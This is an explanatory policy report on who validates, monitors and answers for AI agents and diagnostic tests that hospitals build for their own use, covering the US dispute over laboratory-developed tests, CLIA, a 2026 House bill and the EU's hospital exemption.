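# In-house AI agents: who validates them, who reports their failures and who is liable

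## When the maker and the user of an AI system are the same organisation

Product safety rules mostly assume that one party makes a product and another buys it. With an in-house AI system, a single organisation builds the system, or substantially adapts an existing one, and uses it only in its own work. Hospitals, laboratories, banks, public agencies and AI companies all do this. Some in-house systems are prediction models, which produce a risk score and leave staff to decide what to do. Others are AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps and can act along the way, for example by ordering a test or changing a record.

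A hospital might build an AI agent for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, and use it without selling it to anyone. Its software team starts with a commercial large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT. The team connects the model to patient records and gives it the hospital's triage rules and permission to order blood tests. A nurse types in what the patient reports. The agent then asks for missing details, proposes an urgency level and sends the blood test order to the laboratory.

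Each part of this invented agent has a real counterpart. In April 2026 Vanderbilt Health, a health system in Tennessee, began adding an assistant to its patient portal. The assistant runs on an OpenAI model and uses Vanderbilt's own triage protocols to ask patients follow-up questions. It drafts a message for the patient to send, but it gives no medical advice and does not order anything. MIRA, an agent from a team in Dresden, does order tests, though only in a simulated hospital system that replays real past cases, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). Sentinel, the subject of *From Days to Minutes* (2026), already triages patients in live care, using data from remote monitoring.

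An organisation no longer needs a research group to build its own AI agent. Epic, which makes the record software in many American hospitals, now offers a drag-and-drop "agent factory" (MedCity News, *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents*). Epic reports that one customer had autonomous agents working in its inpatient pharmacy by July 2026 (*Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory*, 2026).

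### If the hospital had bought the agent

A hospital can buy an agent instead of building one. Oracle sells one that drafts laboratory orders from the conversation between doctor and patient, for the doctor to approve. When a hospital buys an agent, people outside the hospital get several chances to catch a fault.

One outside check on an AI system can come before it is sold. For instance, *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) explains that AI for reading pathology slides needs clearance if someone markets it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives this clearance. In the European Union, it comes from a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess devices before they go on sale.

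The fair comparison for an in-house AI tool is often a purchased tool that had a light outside review or none. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation, which found that only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. The makers had instead shown that their devices were substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. Some purchased tools face even less review. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions, a change that worried Goodman and Morgan (2026) in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. Europe long allowed makers of most pathology software to certify that their own products met the rules, with no outside check before use. Under those older rules, makers had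 self-certified 24 of the 26 AI pathology products on the European and British markets, according to *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* (2026).

The buyer can also test the system before accepting it. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that hospitals buy a tool only if the vendor hands over its validation reports, lets them try the tool on local cases and agrees to keep its performance visible after launch. Plenty of buyers may skip these checks, but they have a good reason to make them, since they are about to pay for someone else's work.

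After a sale, a vendor with two hundred customers hears complaints from all of them, and a fault that one hospital notices can lead to a fix for the rest. If the tool still injures a patient, the patient or the hospital can try to sue the vendor, which is a separate party. The risk of a lawsuit gives the vendor a reason to test the tool before selling it.

### If the hospital builds it

An organisation that builds AI for its own use does not sell it, so review before sale does not apply. Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania told the university's health economics institute, Penn LDI, that most academic centres building their own AI interpret it as exempt from FDA oversight. The position in Britain is similar. Under *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, guidance from the British device regulator, MHRA, a hospital that develops device software is a manufacturer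 but can use an exemption if it meets certain conditions. In-house tools also lack a smaller safeguard. American rules require suppliers of certified record software to disclose the intended use, logic and data inputs of the AI tools they supply with it, but HIT Consultant (2025) points out that these rules do not cover tools a hospital develops itself.

An organisation that builds its own AI system can still put it through an acceptance test, but a weaker one. Vanderbilt's legal, compliance, quality and safety teams reviewed its portal assistant. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ChatEHR, an in-house Stanford tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record through an LLM, presented their pilot results to the hospital's executives and got permission for a wider launch. It has some value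 that people other than the programmers judged the tools, but in both places they had the same employer as the programmers.

Complaints now go from one part of the hospital to another. No other hospital runs the same agent, so no other hospital can discover its faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes an extreme version of this at AI companies, which often run models internally with fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. In Kwon and Casper's view, internal use produces none of the user reports, outside research, press coverage or attention from competitors that a product on the market draws. That is too strong for a hospital, where patients see at least some of the results and nurses talk about what goes wrong. But a patient who waited too long in the emergency department is unlikely to know that an agent misjudged the case.

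An injured patient can still sue a hospital that built its own AI agent, but there is no separate maker of the finished product from whom the hospital might recover the damages. Another company supplied the language model, but that model was general-purpose, and the hospital chose to use it for medical work.

When the same organisation makes and uses an AI system, three questions need new answers. Who validates the system by providing evidence that it performs well enough for its intended use? Who reports its failures, and to whom? Who is liable when it does harm?

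### Reasons to expect better tools, and worse ones

In-house tools also have advantages. A hospital can tune a model to its own patients and equipment, the first opportunity listed in *Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice*. It can build a tool for a rare cancer when no company would find that profitable. Hospital executives told the health news site STAT (2026) that one attraction is that staff control how a tool works and can inspect its errors.

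Shah and colleagues at Stanford checked a sample of 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in the autumn of 2025. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations per summary (statements with no support in the patient's record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Companies that sell AI systems do not always publish unfavourable results, but the Stanford team also reported that only one in eight draft shift summaries for nurses was usable in an early pilot.

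Repairs can also be quick. When users at ECU Health in North Carolina complained that an agent's discharge summaries were too long, the hospital changed the agent's instructions straight after launch, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

An organisation that validates its own AI agent has an interest in the result. The same HLTH article reports ECU's statement that another of its agents, which summarises records for transfer nurses, has produced no hallucinations since launch. Stanford found roughly three hallucinations for every four summaries in a broadly similar task. ECU's narrower task may be much easier, or Stanford may have looked harder, since it checked each claim against the record and the article gives no method for ECU's zero. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and this is a general problem with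 self-validation.

Stanford's own figures for benefits are less firm than its other figures. The team estimates that the chat tool saves time worth about $2.2 million a year, based on 100 daily users making three queries each. It counted the users and queries but assumed that each query saves ten minutes, as the paper openly states. An in-house builder may also hope to sell the tool one day, which Digital Health Insights lists among the motives for building.

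Another question is who monitors the system after launch. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, found that monitoring practices were poorly developed across healthcare and that individuals were inventing their own. One informatician wished for something like a car's service manual, with checks at fixed intervals.

### Whose model is it?

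"In-house" covers two kinds of system. A hospital that trains a prediction model on its own records controls the whole model, which stays the same until staff retrain it, although the patients and record-keeping may change. The triage agent is the other kind. The hospital controls the instructions, data connections and permissions, but a vendor controls the language model and may update or withdraw it. After an update, the hospital is using a different system from the one it validated.

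Stanford's ChatEHR includes seven "automations", each a fixed prompt with a fixed task, such as screening patients for transfer. Each new automation gets a test set with answers that clinicians have checked, and the team reruns it whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model. The open-ended chat cannot have such a test set because nobody knows in advance what a doctor will ask, so the team samples the logs and estimates error rates afterwards. Only about 5% of users send feedback on the answers. An agent that reads free text and picks its own next step looks more like the chat than like the automations, so it is likely to be hard to validate before use.

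The hospital can also change the system. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems tend to evolve continuously, because no customers are waiting for a stable version. ECU's overnight fix for long summaries was presumably harmless. But a quick fix to a triage agent's instructions changes a system that somebody has already validated, and it could alter which patients get a blood test.

Platforms like Epic's make it even harder to tell the maker from the user, because one company's model runs inside another company's software under a hospital's instructions. Under the MHRA's guidance for Britain, a hospital is a user if it configures a device within the maker's instructions and a manufacturer if it gives a product a new medical purpose.

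### Measuring accuracy

Validation comes in stages. Internal validation checks a model on cases outside its training data. External validation checks it on independent populations or in independent laboratories, preferably with people who had no part in building it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) adds silent testing, in which the system runs on live cases while staff ignore its output.

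A few numbers recur at each stage. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

Suppose 100,000 people take a test for a condition that 1 in 1,000 of them have. Sensitivity and specificity are both 99%.

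| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Negative result | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100 true cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 healthy people, which makes 999. Of the 1,098 positive results, 99 are right, or 9%. In general, with prevalence as the share of people who have the condition:

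positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 1 person in 10 had the condition, 92% of the same test's positive results would be correct. In a trial with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the figure would be 99%. A hospital that tries out its triage agent on a convenient batch of known cases can therefore get excellent results, but then see many needless blood tests on the ward. This risk applies to language models, which *From Days to Minutes* describes as prone to systematic over-triage, or rating patients as more urgent than they are.

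Papers on prediction models usually report the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is or where the hospital sets the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how many alarms will be false.

### How far a diagnostic test resembles an agent

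Nobody has decades of data on self-validated agents, but hospital laboratories have long made diagnostic tests for their own patients. Like the triage agent's builders, they make the tool, judge it and use it, and a doctor then treats someone based on the result. In the United States they work under CLIA, a 1988 law under which laboratories, rather than individual tests, are certified and inspected. Each laboratory has a director who is responsible for its work, and staff must keep checking that the tests perform. In *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, Weissman, Herman and Reece (2024) propose a similar arrangement for hospital AI. Herman directs a hospital laboratory, so he knows the system well and may be inclined to favour it.

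A test is easier to check than an agent, though, so if self-validation has often failed with tests, that would be a reason to worry about agents, while a mostly good record would be only partly reassuring.

A laboratory test takes one specimen through a fixed procedure to one result. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) argues that evaluators of an agent have to consider the whole sequence of decisions and actions, because an early error can spread. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 20 steps is free of error only 82% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and some get corrected along the way. Validating an agent also takes many more cases than validating a test, because an agent can follow many possible paths.

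Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six language models on a task very close to the triage agent's job. They fed each model a conversation between nurse and patient piece by piece and asked for an urgency level at five points. Earlier studies, which found language models nearly as good as physicians, had used completed emergency records. Agreement with the correct level was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors are penalised more than small ones. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. Most of the 475 conversations were written by a language model rather than by clinicians, which is a reason for some caution, but every model did worse on unfolding conversations than on finished records. A hospital that validated its agent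 on old records, which is the obvious and inexpensive method, would not have detected this drop in performance.

Silent testing is less informative for agents than for prediction models, which work exactly as they would in use. When a silent triage agent proposes a blood test, nobody carries it out, so the agent never receives the result and cannot take its next step. To test the agent past its first action, the hospital has to choose between a simulation and live patients. Researchers have mostly chosen simulation so far. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (2026), a review of the field, found limited use in real care and few studies that measured clinical outcomes or safety.

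## The American dispute over tests that laboratories make for themselves

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For example, a hospital's pathology department might devise a genetic test for a rare tumour because no company sells one. In 2024 the FDA tried to bring these tests under the same law as commercial medical devices. Laboratories sued, and in 2025 they won. The case depended on whether something that an organisation makes only for its own use is a product, and hospitals that build their own AI may come to rely on the answer.

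### What CLIA requires

Congress passed CLIA in 1988. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces the law to negligent practices at some laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s. Missed diagnoses on Pap tests, which look for early signs of cervical cancer, were a major concern, and the new rules limited how much work staff could take on in laboratories that read these tests.

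The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that administers the main federal health insurance programmes, runs the system. Papagiannopoulos describes its requirements in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. Every laboratory that tests human specimens needs a certificate from CMS or accreditation from a body that CMS has approved. If a laboratory develops complex tests, its director must be a licensed physician or hold a doctorate in a relevant science. Federal officials, state officials or the accrediting body inspect each laboratory regularly. Several times a year, the laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organiser sends it samples with known answers and scores its results.

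Before using a test on patients, a laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared kit and uses it unchanged only has to verify that the kit performs to its specifications. If the laboratory alters the kit or makes its own test, it must first establish the specifications itself, as Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) explains. According to a letter to CMS from the Association for Molecular Pathology, AMP (2026), these specifications include accuracy, precision (whether repeat runs agree), the range of values the test can report, analytical sensitivity (how small an amount it can detect) and analytical specificity (whether it ignores similar substances). The last two differ from diagnostic sensitivity and specificity.

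CLIA does not require anyone outside the laboratory to look at these results before the first patient takes the test. Inspectors come later.

The regulations also leave out clinical validity, which is how accurately a test identifies or predicts a medical condition. A laboratory can measure a protein in the blood very accurately even if the protein has nothing to do with the cancer the doctor suspects. The equivalent mistake for a triage agent would be to check that it follows the hospital's triage rules without checking that those rules identify the patients who cannot wait. AMP, one of the groups that defeated the FDA in court, accepts that the regulations have this gap. It says molecular laboratory professionals already confirm clinical validity when they choose a test, but in the same letter it asks CMS to write the requirement into the regulations.

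CLIA also has no public system for reporting tests that harm patients. According to FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, the agency's rule would have required laboratories to report adverse events, register, list their tests, label them and submit them for review before use. Under CLIA alone, a laboratory that discovers a bad result can correct it with the doctor concerned, and other laboratories may never hear of it.

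New York State goes further. Its health department approves individual tests through the Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program, so a laboratory there can't rely on its own judgement alone. Both sides of the federal dispute seem to trust this review. The FDA planned to regulate tests with New York's approval less strictly, and a 2026 bill that would permanently remove LDTs from the FDA's authority would accept the same approval as evidence that a test is valid.

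### From enforcement discretion to the 2024 rule

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976. At the time, specialist staff in hospital laboratories performed most LDTs by hand and in low volumes. The FDA chose not to enforce its device rules for most of these tests, a policy called enforcement discretion.

The two sides still disagree about what the FDA's inaction meant. The FDA told the court that it had claimed authority over these tests since 1977. The judge found no such claim before 1992, when the agency circulated a draft policy. After laboratories objected, the FDA dropped the draft and assured them that it had no plans to regulate their in-house tests as a matter of routine. The FDA thus kept its claim to authority but mostly left it unused, and this suited both sides for a while.

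Meanwhile, laboratories adopted genetic sequencing and automated instruments, and some began selling their testing nationwide from large central sites. In 2010 the FDA said it was reconsidering its policy, and in 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. In 2016 a House committee told the agency to stop and wait for Congress to pass a law.

Congress never passed a law to settle who should regulate LDTs. The VALID Act would have put all diagnostic tests, whoever made them, under a new system at the FDA. The VITAL Act would have confirmed that LDTs belonged under CLIA. Members introduced both bills more than once, but neither passed. In 2020, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, announced in *Rescission of Guidances and Other Informal Issuances Concerning Premarket Review* that the FDA would not require review of LDTs before use. The announcement came during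 the Covid-19 pandemic, when new tests were needed quickly.

By January 2024 the department had reversed its position again, and CMS publicly supported the FDA. Some critics of the FDA's plan wanted to strengthen CLIA instead. CMS (2024) rejected the idea in a joint statement with the FDA, which said that CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". Agencies rarely turn down new powers because they could not use them well, and the admission is still a problem for anyone who wants CMS to do the job.

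The FDA issued its final rule on 6 May 2024. The rule's only change to the regulation's text was to add ten words to the definition of diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". *Ten Words We Won’t Miss* (Gonzalez, 2025) takes its title from this phrase. The agency planned to enforce the rule in stages over four years, starting with reporting and registration and ending with review before use.

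The FDA estimated that the rule would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, an average of about 67 each, and roughly 10,000 new tests every year. It did not intend to fully review all of them. Most existing tests could stay in use, and the FDA also planned to be lenient with tests that a healthcare system made for its own patients to fill an unmet need. But the agency could have withdrawn these promises.

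### Why the court said that a test is not a device

The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), whose members include the large chains Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued within a month. AMP brought its own case, which the court combined with the first. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the laboratories.

Jordan began with the statute's definition of a device, which lists an instrument, a machine, an implant and an "in vitro reagent" (a chemical for testing samples outside the body), among other things, and then adds any similar or related "article". He concluded that every item on the list is a physical object and that an "article" must be one too. A laboratory test, in his view, is a service that trained professionals perform on a specimen because a doctor has asked about a particular patient.

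The FDA answered that a test's reagents and instruments work together to produce a result, so the combination is a "test system" and therefore a device, whoever puts it together. Jordan accepted that a boxed Covid-19 test kit is a device, but not that a laboratory creates another device each time its staff use a set of tools together. He wrote that a radiologist who reads an X-ray depends on a machine that the FDA regulates, but the reading is a service. Similarly, a heart operation is not considered a device because surgeons use instruments to perform it.

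The comparison with the radiologist is less convincing than it looks, because a radiologist normally uses a machine that someone else designed and that the FDA regulates. A laboratory that develops its own test both designs and performs it, and the FDA wanted to check the design. Jordan's reading of the word "device" may still be right, but the analogy doesn't show that outside review of a laboratory's design would be pointless.

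Jordan also noted that Congress wrote separate laws for devices and for laboratories, and he saw no sign that it meant them to overlap. If the FDA had already held power over laboratory tests since 1976, he reasoned, then the 1988 law, CLIA, would have been "largely, if not entirely, pointless". The FDA replied that CLIA governs how well laboratories perform tests, while device law governs how well the tests are designed. The FDA has a fair point, because CLIA also covers laboratories that only run purchased kits, and it would still have been useful even if the FDA had reviewed every LDT. But the history does show that Congress never clearly gave the FDA the job of reviewing LDTs.

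Jordan also found the consequences of the FDA's reading implausible. Breaking device law can be a crime, and on that reading the whole laboratory profession had been breaking it for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's choice not to enforce it.

Jordan held that the FDA had no power to make the rule, so he did not decide whether it was good policy or whether the agency had reasoned badly. Papagiannopoulos thinks the result might have been different a year earlier. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so Jordan had to find the best reading himself.

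The government did not appeal. Jordan had struck the rule down for the whole country, and the FDA restored the old wording on 19 September 2025 in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). A district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so another judge could disagree, but Papagiannopoulos expects the FDA would need a new law from Congress before it could try again.

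### Is outside review worth having?

The laboratories' policy case rests mostly on speed and cost. AMP argues that its members can quickly bring new findings into patient care and modify tests when medical knowledge changes, because they don't have to wait for an agency. Some tests that began in single laboratories later became standard care. Testing for the BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, is the best-known example. The same freedom matters for rare diseases, because companies have little reason to develop tests for them.

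The FDA's own cost analysis helped opponents of the rule. The agency estimated that the rule would cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades, a range so wide that it was far from sure of the cost. It also conceded that laboratories might raise prices and have less money for developing tests. The blood banks' association, which had joined a coalition against the rule, also feared damage to patient care, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

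AMP adds that laboratories have done well in proficiency testing for a decade or more. These results deserve weight, but proficiency testing mainly shows whether a laboratory gets the right answer about a sample, and it can't show whether that answer is useful for treating the patient.

The FDA and its supporters argue that a wrong result is equally dangerous to the patient whether the test came from a company or a laboratory, so they see no reason for different rules. They add that the old exemption made sense for a hospital laboratory with a handful of manual tests but makes much less sense for a business that tests specimens from all over the country. Some companies had offered tests as LDTs even though no single laboratory had designed, made and used them, as the FDA's traditional definition required.

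The FDA also said that it had numerous examples of bad tests, but it described them only as "potentially" inaccurate or unsafe and said that they "have or may have" harmed patients. The examples are reason for concern, but they do not give a failure rate. Without one, it is hard to say whether the rule would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost.

The argument about national sales applies well to a chain like Quest but poorly to a hospital that tests only its own patients. The argument that a test is part of a doctor's care for a patient fits the hospital much better than the chain. An in-house AI agent is closer to the hospital's test, so the FDA's point about scale applies only weakly to it. The point about clinical validity still applies in full, because a useless result is just as useless when few patients are tested.

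### Congress and CMS in 2026

On 19 May 2026 Neal Dunn, a Florida congressman and physician, introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would write Jordan's conclusion into law by stating that LDTs are not devices. It would also fill some of CLIA's gaps by allowing a laboratory, from two years after enactment, to use an LDT on patients only if it had "reasonable assurance" of both analytical and clinical validity.

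The laboratory would judge for itself whether it had that assurance. The bill lists eleven kinds of evidence for clinical validity and lets a laboratory rely on just one. The list includes clinical studies, but also published literature and case histories. Relying on one kind may be sensible for a well-understood gene, since a laboratory shouldn't have to rediscover what the gene does, but a few case histories would be weak evidence for a new test.

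Outside review would be voluntary. A laboratory could ask the FDA or another approved reviewer to affirm that a test meets the standard, and the reviewer would have 60 days to answer. If the reviewer affirmed the test, CMS could no longer challenge its validity for the affirmed uses, according to *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The summary adds that the test could also serve as a companion diagnostic, which doctors use to decide whether a patient should receive a particular drug.

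One provision would weaken this review badly. If a reviewer concludes that a test will probably cause serious harm and the laboratory fails to resolve the problem, the laboratory can still avoid a report to the government by stopping use of the test within ten days and telling the reviewer. It may later submit the test again, to the same reviewer or a different one. This makes laboratories less afraid to seek review, but CMS might never learn about the worst tests, including any harm they had already done.

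The bill is stronger on reporting. A laboratory that learns that an inaccurate LDT result caused serious harm would have to report it to CMS, within five days for a death or an imminent threat to public health and quarterly for other serious harm. Serious harm includes a missed diagnosis that delays critical treatment, so the duty would cover more than physical injury from the test itself. But the duty would begin only when the laboratory became aware of the error, and a doctor who treats a patient based on a wrong result may never discover the mistake.

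*New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), from ASCP, a society of clinical pathologists, highlights a public database of these tests and their validation. The bill itself requires a website but states only that public access "may include" test details and error reports.

| | CLIA now | FDA's 2024 rule | The 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before use | None, except in New York | Yes, with exceptions | Voluntary |
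| Evidence of clinical validity | Not required | Part of FDA oversight | Required, but the laboratory judges it |
| Central list of tests | None | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious harm | No federal system for LDTs | To the FDA | To CMS |

The bill looks unlikely to pass soon. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) noted in June that it had no cosponsors when it was introduced and no companion bill in the Senate, and that Dunn retires at the end of the year. The bill will also lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), one of the bodies that accredit laboratories, stresses in *New House bill targets LDT regulations* that laboratories would have new reporting duties.

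CMS may act before Congress does. In July 2026, it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations, which have barely changed since 1992. Their questions included how laboratories validate their own tests. In its reply, AMP proposed the requirement for clinical validity and argued that CMS could adopt it without a new law because CLIA already requires tests to be "valid and reliable". If CMS agrees, it will have to acquire the expertise it said in 2024 that it lacked. The health department dissolved its advisory committee on laboratories in 2025, so CMS has also lost a source of advice.

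The changes may well loosen the rules instead. Sundling reports that the clinical pathologists' society expects CMS to propose this, and she urged readers to ask for stronger rules before comments closed on 14 September.

### When the laboratory writes AI software

Papagiannopoulos thinks lawyers could use Jordan's reasoning in disputes over medical software, although the case was not about AI. How well it would work depends on who runs the software and what data they run it on.

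The easiest case is a laboratory that writes a program to interpret its own results, such as an AI that looks for mutations in sequencing data, and has staff run it as one step of a test. By Jordan's reasoning, the program looks like one more tool for delivering a service, and the FDA would struggle to use it as grounds for regulating the test. CLIA would still apply, so the laboratory would have to show that the whole test works. It is much less clear how the laboratory should check the AI part. CMS and the CDC asked about this in their July request, and also asked whether the regulations should mention AI at all.

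If the software and the laboratory are in different organisations, CLIA may not apply either. Some facilities receive data from a laboratory and return only an interpretation. According to Epstein Becker Green, CLIA is generally thought not to cover them, based on guidance from CMS. Such a facility could argue that it provides a service and so falls outside device law too. A judge might hesitate to agree, because Jordan relied partly on Congress having given laboratories their own regulator, and these facilities have none.

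Taken literally, his point about physical objects could put all standalone software outside the FDA's authority, including commercial products. The FDA has already authorised well over a thousand AI devices, so a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

Jordan defined an LDT as the work of a "single clinical laboratory" but did not explain what happens when more than one organisation helps to develop it, as when a laboratory builds a tool on a commercial language model. Under Dunn's bill, a laboratory's own test could still include technology from other companies as long as the laboratory took responsibility for it, and the software could run on computers elsewhere. The bill would also count digital images of pathology slides as laboratory data. A pathology department could therefore build a slide-reading AI on a vendor's model and use it on patients without any outside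 review.

The triage agent would not be protected in this way. CLIA covers the examination of material from the human body, and the bill also covers the data that comes from it, but the agent works from what patients tell a nurse. The hospital's software team is not a certified laboratory either. The hospital could argue that triage is a professional service and the agent merely a tool for it. Jordan's comparison with the radiologist would help that argument, but there would be no equivalent of CLIA to make a director legally responsible for the agent or require inspections of it.

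## Hospital exemptions in European, British and American device law

Under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a hospital that meets certain conditions can make a device and use it on its own patients without most of the duties of a commercial manufacturer. The rule has applied in full since May 2021. A separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests of samples such as blood or tissue, has its own Article 5(5) with nearly the same conditions. If a hospital doesn't meet the conditions, its device generally needs a CE mark like a commercial product.

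These rules cover software only if it is a medical device. That depends on the purpose its maker intends, and diagnosing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease all count as medical purposes. A program that shortens discharge letters is probably not a device. The triage agent almost certainly is, because it judges how urgently a patient needs care and orders tests.

### Article 5(5), condition by condition

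The *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), gives the most detailed explanation of the conditions. MDCG's interpretation carries weight because the group brings together the national regulators who would inspect a hospital, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

MDCG's examples of in-house devices include software that a health institution develops and its own professionals use on site, which fits the triage agent well. The hospital counts as the manufacturer even though a company supplied the language model. In MDCG's view, a hospital manufactures a device when it combines existing products into a new one. Article 5(5) also applies when a hospital gives a medical purpose to a product sold only for research, and a general-purpose language model is closely comparable to such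 a product.

The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. Countries define a legal entity differently. Several hospitals under one organiser may be able to share an agent, while two institutions in the same building may be unable to. Staff can use the software remotely, but the MDCG excludes from the exemption apps in which patients enter data outside the institution for professionals to use. A portal assistant like Vanderbilt's would therefore need a CE mark in Europe if its purpose made it a device.

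Hospitals may freely share written protocols, including instructions for making an in-house device, because MDCG does not regard a protocol as a device. The instructions for making a chemical test are easy to distinguish from the test itself, but much of what the hospital contributed to the triage agent is text, namely the triage rules and the instructions to the language model. If the hospital emailed that text to a neighbouring hospital, it might be sharing a protocol or transferring part of a device, and the guidance doesn't settle which. Either way, a neighbouring hospital that built its own agent from the text would also be a manufacturer and would have to meet every condition itself.

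The hospital needs a quality management system, meaning set procedures for matters such as assigning responsibility, controlling risks and correcting faults. A laboratory that makes diagnostics must comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG says the standard alone is not enough because it does not cover how a laboratory manufactures a test. For other devices, including most software, Article 5(5) requires an "appropriate" system but no particular standard, so an outside certifier may never review the software team's procedures.

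**Safety and performance.** In-house devices must meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation, which also applies to commercial devices. The exemption thus removes the outside assessment but keeps most of the substantive requirements. For example, the hospital must manage the risk of user error, such as a busy nurse accepting a wrong urgency level from the triage agent because the agent is usually right.

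The hospital has to justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough. MDCG expects the hospital to search the market before it builds the device and to repeat the search regularly. One of MDCG's examples is a hospital that treats children when the CE-marked products are only for adults. A device made purely to save money does not qualify.

This condition could be hard for the triage agent to meet. The hospital may prefer its own agent because it follows local triage rules and works with the local record system, but these are needs of the hospital, and Article 5(5) refers to needs of patients. A better argument would be that the commercial products perform worse on this hospital's patients. To show that convincingly, the hospital would have to test its agent against a commercial one, which would also help validate the agent. But MDCG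 does not require such a test and lets hospitals rely on sources such as manufacturers' information and scientific conferences.

If an equivalent commercial product appears later, the hospital's justification for starting remains valid, but the hospital should begin moving to that product. MDCG sets no deadline for the move.

**Documentation and public declaration.** The hospital must document the device's design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for the regulator to judge whether it is safe. For diagnostics, EU law requires this documentation only in the highest risk class, though a country can extend the requirement to lower classes. The hospital must also publish a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the safety requirements, or explains which ones it does not fully meet. MDCG's template for the declaration has columns for risk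 class and intended purpose but none for error rates, so a patient could learn from it that the triage agent exists but not how often it is wrong.

Article 5(5) requires the hospital to review its experience with the device and take all necessary corrective action, but not to report incidents to anyone. MDCG tells hospitals to check whether national law requires reporting. A commercial manufacturer must report serious incidents to the authorities, currently within 15 days at most. If the triage agent sent a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, the hospital would have to fix the agent, but in some countries it might not have to tell the regulator.

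The exemption does not cover devices made on an industrial scale, a term that neither regulation defines. MDCG suggests looking at volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says a hospital should not make more devices than it needs. This guidance helps little with software, because one copy of the agent could triage every patient. But MDCG accepts that a laboratory can run an in-house test on many specimens without reaching industrial scale, and the same reasoning would probably keep a busy triage agent within the exemption.

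| Condition | What the hospital does, and when | Who outside can check, and when |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Keeps the device within its legal entity throughout its life | Regulator, on request or inspection |
| Quality management | Sets up procedures before manufacture and follows them | Regulator; for an accredited laboratory, also its accreditation body |
| Safety and performance | Assesses the device before use and after critical changes | Regulator, on request or inspection |
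| No equivalent product | Searches the market before building, then regularly | Regulator, on request or inspection |
| Documentation | Writes the file and keeps it up to date | Regulator, on request or inspection |
| Public declaration | Publishes it and updates it when necessary | Anyone, once it is public |
| Review and correction | Collects data and complaints during use | Regulator, on request, or through incident reports where national law requires them |
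| No industrial scale | Justifies the number it makes | Regulator, case by case |

Article 5(5) requires no outside approval before a hospital first uses the agent on patients. Some countries may require the hospital to notify the regulator when it starts using a device, and any country can restrict particular types of in-house device. A government worried about triage agents could therefore limit them without a new EU law.

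The conditions are still worth having because they oblige a hospital to produce evidence that an inspector can demand later, and careful staff will find some faults while writing it. Inspectors have published findings on how well hospitals comply when nobody asks for the evidence.

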